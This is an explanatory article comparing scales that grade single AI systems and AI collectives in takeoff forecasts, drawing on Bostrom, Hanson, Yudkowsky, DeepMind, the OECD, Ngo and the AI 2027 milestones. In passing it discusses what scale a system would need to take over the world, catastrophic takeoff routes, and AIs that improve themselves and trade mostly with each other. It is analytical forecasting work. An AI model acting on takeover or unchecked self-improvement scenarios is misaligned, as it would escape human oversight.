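# Capability levels for individual AIs and AI collectives in takeoff scenarios

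## Why grade one AI and a group of AIs separately?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about where it starts and ends, but most describe it as a series of stages, such as an AI that matches a professional programmer, then one that can replace a whole research staff, then one far ahead of everybody. Each stage is a *capability level*, a named grade on an ordered scale of what an AI can do. Some levels describe a single AI, others describe the joint output of thousands, and many scales mix the two.

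A level needs a *threshold*, the condition a system must meet to count as having reached it. For the level "translates as well as a professional", a testable threshold would be that clients in blind comparisons prefer the system's translations to a certified translator's at least half the time. The certified translators' measured performance is the *human baseline*, which should specify who the people are and what time and tools they have. If the translators had only ten minutes and no dictionary, the same AI might reach a higher level without having improved.

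An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Two people who open the same chatbot are using two instances of one model. Developers usually wrap a model in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold might let the model run code, keep notes between sessions and hand parts of a job to other instances. An individual AI is one instance working on a task with its tools but without help from other instances. A *collective* is many instances, of one model or several, whose joint output the rater scores, such as a thousand instances that each write part of a large program. An assistant whose scaffold passes work to three other instances is also a collective, even if the customer sees only one chat window.

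### A good professional, copied 100,000 times

Suppose a company trains a model that does legal and technical work about as well as a good professional, never better, but ten times as fast. It runs 100,000 instances, which do a million hours of professional work every hour. If they had to check five million contracts for a certain clause, and each contract would take a lawyer one hour, they would finish in five hours. A firm of 10,000 lawyers working forty-hour weeks would need about three months.

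Next, give them a job of 1,000 hours in which every step depends on the result of the step before. One instance finishes it in 100 hours and the other 99,999 have nothing to do. Or give them a problem that no good professional could solve, however long she worked at it. Copies with the same blind spots will probably all fail in the same way. (If each had some small chance of hitting on the answer, and a cheap test could recognise it, numbers would start to help again.)

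One instance of this company's AI rates as a fast, good professional. The collective checks contracts better than any firm, but it does the chained job no better than one of its members. A single grade for the company's AI would leave out one of these facts.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) drew a version of this distinction in *Superintelligence*, long before such models existed. He used "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. He conceded that this was vague, and divided superintelligence into three forms.

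A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a human brain simulated on fast hardware, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at ten thousand times normal speed. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and qualitatively smarter, by a margin at least as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.

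Speed and numbers help with different kinds of work. Speed helps with long sequences of steps that must be done in order. Numbers help when people can divide a problem into parts, work on them in parallel and verify each one separately; Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and operating a hamburger franchise. Some problems can't be handled either way, because their parts all depend on each other and nobody can tell whether half-finished work is right. Bostrom suspects that certain kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough are like this. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which was written by one recluse.

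*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, goes further and suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task, since it avoids most of the communication overhead. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. The guide considers the objection that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but discounts it because one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. The objection is weaker still for copies of a single model, because they all start with the same knowledge.

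Copies of an AI can be far easier to organise than human staff. Bostrom points out that identical programs can share a goal and could pass on what they have learned by swapping data files, whereas a firm has to train every recruit. He also thinks a collective that became integrated enough might turn into a single mind, so the line between an individual AI and a collective isn't fixed.

Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If every ten billion people include one Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence, even though no inhabitant need be smarter than people who have already lived. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion objected that a shortage of geniuses is not what limits scientific progress. By that participant's count,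 significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. These counts cannot show which explanation is right, but under either one, MegaEarth's output cannot be inferred from its population alone.

Bostrom sets a very high threshold for collective superintelligence. He writes that a 50% rise in world population would not meet it, because his baseline is the performance of the early twenty-first century, including its existing organisations. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as already superintelligent, because they show capabilities that individual humans do not have. The two need not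 disagree about any fact, since Weyl compares an organisation with a person, while Bostrom compares a future organisation with existing ones.

### One person or all of humanity

Bostrom draws takeoff as a curve that rises through a series of horizontal lines. Takeoff begins when an AI reaches the lowest line, the human baseline, which he defines as the effective ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. His baseline describes an idealised person, whereas a measured human baseline describes people who took a test. The civilization baseline, well above Bostrom's human baseline, is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He fixes both lines at roughly their 2014 levels so that they don't rise as people acquire better tools. Takeoff is complete at *strong superintelligence*, a level vastly greater than humanity's combined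 ability.

Those two baselines are far apart, and plain superintelligence can fall between them. A system that outclasses the best living physicist, general and novelist at their own work is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it may still fall far short of what billions of people can do together with their universities, firms and supply chains. A forecast that AI will "reach superintelligence" in some year therefore tells readers little unless the forecaster specifies whether the AI has to beat individuals or everyone combined.

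Writers also define takeoff speeds differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts months or years.

### One system or a community of them?

In an older dispute, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI or a group of AIs would become far more capable. They debated in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

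Yudkowsky expected what he called, borrowing the phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team has a few deep insights and builds an AI good enough to reprogram itself. The improved version reprograms itself again, and so on. In this scenario the important steps all happen inside one system, so the individual grade is the one to watch. Yudkowsky cared most about the point at which an AI can do AI theory the way human researchers do.

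Hanson thought this had a small chance of happening, but enough of one that somebody should work on it. He argued against it from economic history. Farming and industry each raised growth rates enormously, but the places that started them gained only a limited advantage because other places copied and traded with them. Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse and working hypertext in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools that would help build better tools. The tools were brilliant, but the team never pulled far ahead of anyone, even at making tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

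*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's next guide, illustrates the problem with rough numbers. If Google makes web search 10% faster and its own staff spend half a percent of their hours searching, Google's work speeds up by only 0.05%, which is too little to cause an explosion. A project can pull far ahead of the rest of the world only once it produces most of what it needs for its own improvement. Bostrom calls this point the crossover.

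Hanson's view of growth led him to measure capability as total capacity to do things, something like economic product. By that measure, he estimated, a system able to take over the world has to be about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, because there are nearly that many humans. His economic models also combine the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky answered with an old joke from software management: if one woman can have a baby in nine months, can nine women have one in a month? He said that a hundred times as many people is nowhere near the same as a hundred times as many years. The invented company above supports Hanson on contracts and Yudkowsky on the chained job.

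Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's scenario as he understood it, though he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. In that scenario, a population of specialised AIs collectively surpasses any human, though no single AI does. Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist, because doing biology research at a human level requires a mind that could learn many other jobs. He also thought that AIs built on different designs would find it very hard to share what they had learned.

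He looks right about generality, as one language model now does many kinds of work, but less right about the barrier to sharing. CeSIA notes that many current language models use the same basic architecture and similar training data, and that laboratories often adopt each other's techniques quickly. Instances can also send each other text and code. The result is a collective of generalists, which resembles the scenario Hanson favoured, an economy of simulated human brains, more than the one Yudkowsky attacked. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson pictured billions of such machine workers packed into skyscrapers.

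J. Storrs Hall had already argued for the community on different grounds. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he suggested that a single mind, however fast and long-lived, may become so set in its ways that it gets stuck, while science as a whole shows no such limit because mavericks keep overturning the orthodoxy. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement requires AIs at the level of research scientists and a community of them, and that any takeoff would therefore come more slowly than people imagined. His condition combines an individual grade with a collective one. Hall also asked whether a sped-up AI of average intelligence would "simply get a lot of work done" without ever improving itself, which is roughly the case of the company with 100,000 instances.

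A year later, in a talk called "Engineering Utopia" at a workshop of the AGI-08 conference, Hall gave figures for a collective takeoff. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) quotes his figures, in which the AI community grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. That is one doubling about every seven months.

Sotala compared this with an argument by the writer Magnus Vinding, who held that a lone human is hardly more capable than a lone chimpanzee. The species differ because millions of humans accumulate knowledge and cooperate. On this view, matching one person is not a very important level for an AI to reach. To threaten humanity, it would have to match a whole society, and the easiest way to do that would be to trade with the existing one, because much of that society's know-how is unwritten.

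Sotala found this compelling but doubted that it would hold for long. He replied that unwritten know-how is largely pattern recognition, which machines were getting good at. People would also seem very slow to an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as they do. If another AI finished a job in what felt like an hour, a human would seem to take a month and a half. So AIs might trade with people at first but eventually trade almost entirely with each other, at least for work that needs no factory, until the AI community takes off as a group. In a comment on Sotala's essay, Vadim Kosoy defended the opposite possibility, arguing that one AI outthinking all of humanity would be less surprising than it sounds because a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) kept individual and collective takeoff as separate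 routes to disaster. That seems sensible, since both sides relied mostly on analogy.

If Yudkowsky was right, a forecaster should track the best single system and would learn little from adding up instances. If Hanson or Hall was right, the combined capability of AIs could pass humanity's without any single AI doing anything very startling. The debate also conflated how many AIs do the work with how many owners they have, and these numbers can differ. CeSIA uses "polarity" for the concentration of power among AI systems or organisations. One company running 100,000 instances would be both a single project, as Yudkowsky expected, and a community of minds, as Hall expected. Anyone watching that company would need one grade for its individual AIs and another for the group.

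### What a scale has to state

Calling an AI "superhuman at programming" leaves out most of what a rating needs to specify. One missing detail is what is being rated, which could be one instance with its tools or everything a company can run at once. Another is the comparison, which could be the median professional, the best one alive, a team or all of humanity, and how much time they get. Some scales use percentiles of skilled adults, and some definitions of superintelligence use large groups of experts. The rating also needs to specify the tasks, because the mix can determine the result. The 100,000 instances outrank every law firm on earth if the tasks are separate contracts to check, but they score as one fast professional if each step of a job depends on the last.

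## What scales grade a single AI?

Most scales grade a single AI by comparing it with people. Raters can rank the system among human workers, compare it with the full range of an adult's abilities, or work out how much time an expert would need to match its performance. One well-known measure doesn't use a human comparison, but nobody can calculate it.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Position* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced that single threshold with a scale called Levels of AGI, which they had first circulated in 2023. Its two dimensions are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples below date from September 2023.

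| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | crowdsourced human work (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
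| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in early versions) | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | none yet |

The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a rater would compare a system's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults. A narrow system gets the level it reaches on its own task. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code in 2023, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it was still at that level on most other tasks, including mathematical ones.

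"Levels of AGI" calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. The system has to outperform every individual human, which is less demanding than outperforming a large organisation.

Autonomy has a separate scale, because a capable system may still work under close human control. At level 0, people do everything themselves. AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks at level 1, a consultant that people call on at level 2, an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work while people guide it at level 4, and an agent that works alone at level 5. Better performance makes the higher levels workable, but people can still choose a lower one, as when the owner of a fully self-driving car drives it for pleasure. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

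Anyone grading a general system has to decide which tasks count, how many it must pass, and whether any are compulsory. Morris and colleagues left these questions open and proposed no benchmark, but they described what a good one would need. It would test language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills and creativity, as well as what they call metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if human judges have to mark some of them. Testers would have to decide which tools the human competitors may use. For instance, a self-driving car should probably compete with a driver who has modern safety aids. Testers would also have to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

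The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a rival scale. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as too abstract to measure in practice. Morris and colleagues had a partial answer, which is that testers can refuse a level as soon as they find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If the system passes nearly everything, including newly added tasks, testers can award the level, because any failures they have missed are probably too unusual to matter. The required pass rate would be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

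Comparing AIs with people works better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Testers can recruit a sample of accountants and find the median one, but to show that nobody alive can beat a system, they need a field like chess, where the best players in the world compete in public. Level 5, where most of a takeoff happens, also has no upper end, so a program that narrowly beats the world chess champion gets the same grade as one that could beat him after giving away its queen.

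### Profiles across domains

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators grade AI from level 1 to level 5 in each of nine domains of human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the indicators, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. On the language scale, keyword search is at level 1, while a system at level 3 reliably gets meanings right. A system at level 5 handles tone and humour, thinks critically and can learn any language from a small sample.

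According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, an AI reaches a level when it reliably has most of the abilities in that level's description. In November 2024, experts placed large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. They gave the models a 3 because the models met most of that level's description, although they reasoned poorly and sometimes made up facts.

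The published ratings describe the best AI of any kind in each domain. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, earned the 3 for creativity, whereas language models were typically at level 2. Planning and logic software earned the 2 for problem solving. Language models could read a problem in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. No individual AI matched the full set of published ratings, so grading a single model requires rating it afresh in every domain.

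The ratings can be criticised for relying heavily on opinion, because formal tests of social interaction and creativity are scarce and experts filled the gaps. The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with the ratings, and calls this edition a beta version. It defends the approach by arguing that human abilities change slowly, so a scale built on them should stay useful while AI systems overtake one benchmark after another. It also lists faults, including that some domains use average people as the baseline and others use experts. The indicators don't yet account for systems made of several AIs.

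*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses the indicators to describe four scenarios. In one, "Progress Stalls," the scores for 2030 are the same as those for November 2024.

| Domain | November 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
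| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and thought that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any scenario. They also described variants, including "AGI", which scores 5 in every domain, and "Superintelligence", which scores above 5 in the first seven domains and 5 in the two physical ones. "Superintelligence" would surpass the most capable individual humans at most or all tasks, but the indicators don't describe anything above 5, so the label is no more detailed than level 5 of the DeepMind scale. In another variant, "Forgetful AI", progress continues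 but memory stays at 3. This also lowers social interaction to 2 and problem solving to 3, since both depend on memory.

In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD promised an update in early 2026 covering 2025 systems. In June 2026, the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project featured a new measure of how closely AI matches the requirements of different occupations, but no new ratings. The November 2024 figures are therefore best treated as a historical record.

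A profile can also be reduced to one number, as in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Three domains concern memory: holding information briefly, storing it for the long term, and retrieving it later. Two cover sight and hearing, and three cover literacy, maths and general knowledge, which people mostly learn at school. The last two are reasoning about unfamiliar problems and speed at simple tasks.

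Each domain is worth 10 points, which the scorers divide further. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 for reasoning. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

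*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with taking its domains from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after an AI fails at it. It also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether good answers to a tester's prompts are enough. The weights are also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the total to a sensory and motor domain. An AI with a flawless mind and no body could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but only 0.5 out of 1 on the LAPITHS scale if it got zero for the sensory and motor half. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. That aim is reasonable, but readers need to know about it before comparing the two scores.

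### How long the expert gets

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, built a scale out of the time that the human competitor gets. A system is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. He gave these examples of what an AI would have to do better than the experts:

- **One second:** answer trivia questions, recognise objects, tell whether a sentence is grammatical.
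- **One minute:** answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, blur part of a photo.
- **One hour:** sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions.
- **One day:** write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers.
- **One month:** found a startup, supervise a large project, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery.
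- **One year:** basically everything. People can nearly always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into shorter parts.

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He compared AIs with experts because most people have little experience of most tasks, but doubted that the exact cut-off among experts would matter much.

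The time limit in t-AGI applies only to the human. Ngo ignored how long the AI takes and how many copies of it run, because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a tiny share of the world's computing power. So t-AGI grades an individual AI only if the rater adds that a single instance must do the work. Ngo's (t,n)-AGI extends the scale to groups of people, and the last of OpenAI's five levels also refers to a group, since it describes an AI that can do the work of an organisation.

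In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes objected that what a person does in the time matters as much as how much time they spend. He thought AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person about a month. But it seemed to him that language models would never be able to do a month of original research on a new kind of laser sensor, because the researcher spends that month building up concepts that exist nowhere else. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that it would master them closer together than people would otherwise expect. He added that an expert's month-long summary of a book would also contain interconnected new concepts, so beating it would be harder than it sounds.

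Another participant asked how to classify a system that is a one-second AGI at some tasks and a one-day AGI at others, and suggested defining t as the time at which the system meets the standard on most tasks. This gives the system a single grade, but the grade depends on which tasks are counted, as it does on the DeepMind scale. Unlike that scale, t gives forecasters a number they can plot over time. Ngo guessed, very roughly, that it would grow tenfold every year and a half. The time horizon measured by the evaluator METR is closely related to t.

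### A continuum without levels

Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the Levels of AGI paper, and Marcus Hutter proposed a far more abstract measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted one that would fit any agent, human or not, and treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

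- **π** is the agent, which they describe as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of noughts and crosses is one, with a reward for winning.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it measures success.
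- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some chosen reference computer. It measures complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the final score, the sum of the agent's successes with simple environments counting most.

Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 scores about 0.119. A second agent that earns 0.5, 0.9 and 1 scores about 0.092, even though it does better in two of the three environments.

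Nobody can compute the exact sum, because it has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) therefore approximated the sum. They drew a random sample of programs to serve as environments, stopped each trial after a limited number of steps, and used the average reward to compare several simple learning algorithms.

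A deeper objection is that the score depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of machine can change the scores so drastically that they called the measure subjective. Defenders can answer that a small, natural machine avoids the worst cases, though no theorem establishes which machine is natural. In takeoff scenarios, the kinds of work that matter most to a forecaster contribute almost nothing to the total, because simulating a law firm or a laboratory takes an enormous program. The measure allows comparisons far above human level, which none of the other scales does well, but no particular score has a defined meaning.

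### One label for a jagged system

AI systems tend to be *jagged*, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A hypothetical jagged system might have these percentiles among skilled adults: programming 99, mathematics 99, translation 95, legal research 90, essay writing 75, medical diagnosis 75, reading charts 55, planning a month's work 20, learning unfamiliar software 10, and remembering a client from one week to the next 2. Two systems to compare with it are one at the 62nd percentile in everything and the same jagged system after its developers raise its memory to the 50th percentile.

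| Way of grading | Jagged system | Even system | Jagged system, better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 62 | 55 |
| Minimum | 2 | 62 | 10 |
| Share of tasks at the 50th percentile or above | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Share of tasks at the 90th percentile or above | 40% | 0% | 40% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score drags it down. The first two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but the jagged one looks close to useless when judged by its minimum score. The even system passes more tasks if a pass means the 50th percentile, and the jagged one passes more if it means the 90th. The DeepMind label also depends on the cutoff, since the jagged system is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but only an Emerging one if it means nine in ten.

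The mean is less reliable than it looks, because moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile can take a far larger gain in skill than moving from the 50th to the 51st. It also barely reflects progress at the top. If the system's programming improves until no living person can compete with it, the mean rises by a tenth of a point and the rest of the table hardly changes. But that improvement may matter most for takeoff if it speeds up the development of the next AI.

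Real scores have the same problem. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average used by Hendrycks and colleagues lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He recalculated their results with a family of means controlled by a number p. Lower values of p give low scores more influence; p = 1 is the ordinary mean, p = 0 the geometric mean, and p = −1 the harmonic mean. His own score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues give it 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

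Fourati is right that an average can hide a missing ability, but the score he proposes instead also depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Replacing them with one percentage point would have given about 39%. He notes that his score is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence for his score, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

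The best way to grade a system depends on whether something else can compensate for its weaknesses. A company that uses the jagged system only for programming and legal research can ignore its memory, and a scaffold that keeps notes on each client might make up for much of the weakness. If the company wants it to run a client's project alone for a month, its weak memory can make the whole project fail, so the minimum is the better guide. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels in each model's documentation, so users can look up the abilities their work needs.

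## Which milestones do takeoff forecasts use?

Takeoff forecasters mostly use milestones based on the skills needed to build better AI, and seldom use an AI that matches people at everything. A system with those skills can make the next one arrive sooner even if it is very bad at, for example, reading charts. Small differences in how a milestone is worded matter a great deal. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence warns that a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for somebody who expects powerful AI within a few years. The wording also determines whether a milestone measures one AI, a workforce of copies, or the effect of that workforce on the company that runs it.

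### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates more and more of its own research until it has built a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. He and the forecaster Eli Lifland set out the exact milestones in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025):

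- **Superhuman coder (SC):** With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. The system must also do the same for other top coders with different specialities.
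- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** The numbers and speed are the same, but the AI does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** The numbers and speed are the same again. The AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** At every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best human professional is twice that professional's lead over the median one in the whole field. The comparison is with individual people.

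The coder milestone is defined for a workforce of AI agents. To reach it, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best coder. In one hour they would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of that coder, or 900 for every human researcher. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the same definition, except that it requires 30 agents for each research engineer instead of each researcher, which makes the total smaller. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers were engineers, the company would need 12,000 agents, which would do the work of 360,000 top coders.

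The 5% condition limits how much of the company's computing power the AI can use to do this work. An AI that needed half the company's computers would fail, however well it programmed. The company in the example could in principle get the work of 18 million coders by using all its computers, but it would then have none left for training models or running experiments.

An agent can also consist of several instances. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies of its AI researcher in 2027, and they treat these as equivalent to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans, or one faster agent for every four copies. This conversion is reasonable for work that the copies can divide among themselves, but not for a job whose steps must be done in order.

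To turn the milestones into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a measure of how much each one would speed up the company's progress on AI software, which they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that the company improves its AI software as much in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI released after 2024, with computing power held fixed in both cases. They estimate that superhuman coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold but overall progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

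| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date | Date in the scenario's race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The dates depend heavily on these multipliers. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland think human researchers working without AI would need 19 years to get from a SAR to a SIAR. With a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250 along the way, the same work takes about four months.

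The evidence for the multipliers is weak. For the SAR, one method multiplied the gains from several causes and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. Two methods based on small surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. The agreement between these two methods provides less support than it seems to, because both use the same estimate (2.5 times) for the benefit of making every researcher as good as the best. The human-only times are even less certain. The 80% interval for the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the interval for the step from SIAR to ASI runs from 2.4 to a million years.

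### Replacing the staff

In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with a single model of the whole period, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. An AI meets this standard if a present-day project with the AI and no human coders would progress as fast as the same project with its human coders and no AI. The AC is allowed to use 5% of the project's computing power.

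An AC is a much lower bar than the superhuman coder (SC). If the company has 1,000 coders, an AC has to match their combined output, whereas an SC has to match hundreds of thousands of copies of the best one. Both milestones are defined by the output of a whole workforce, and neither specifies how good a single instance must be. A very large number of mediocre instances could qualify as an AC, provided they could organise themselves and some of them could handle the hardest parts of the code.

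Human coders can still be useful to a project that has an AC. Suppose that a project's human coders can produce 100 units of work a week without AI, its AIs can produce 100 without humans, and the two together produce 180. The AIs meet the AC threshold, but firing the humans would still cut output by 44%. Planned Obsolescence uses a stricter comparison for "full automation of AI R&D", which requires that the leading company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. That milestone covers research as well as coding, and it measures only the effect on the company.

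The next milestone is still called the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but it no longer requires 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed. In the new model, a SAR can fully automate AI R&D. It must qualify as an AC and also have what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must be good enough that the project's research goes as well as if every human researcher had the taste of the best one. The SAR gets 1% of the project's computing power to meet this standard, because people currently spend less labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

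A SIAR has the same computing limits and the doubled lead over the best human researcher. The remaining two milestones cover work in general:

- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work. In the detailed test, someone drops the AI into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States.
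- **ASI** faces the same test, except that its lead over the best human at these jobs must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

The detailed test for TED-AI requires enough instances to do many jobs at once, although the short definition sounds like a rating of one AI. Using half of the country's AI computing power, the AI must be able to do any 10% of the jobs it has the skill for at the same time. If there were 40 million remote jobs, it would need the skill for 38 million and enough instances for any 3.8 million of those. A highly skilled system that needed a whole data centre for each instance would fail.

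The AI Futures Project describes the link between research skills and general skills as very rough. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) needs superhuman ability only at AI research, so it could arrive before a top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) if other skills are harder to automate, or after it if they are easier.

### Twice the gap between best and median

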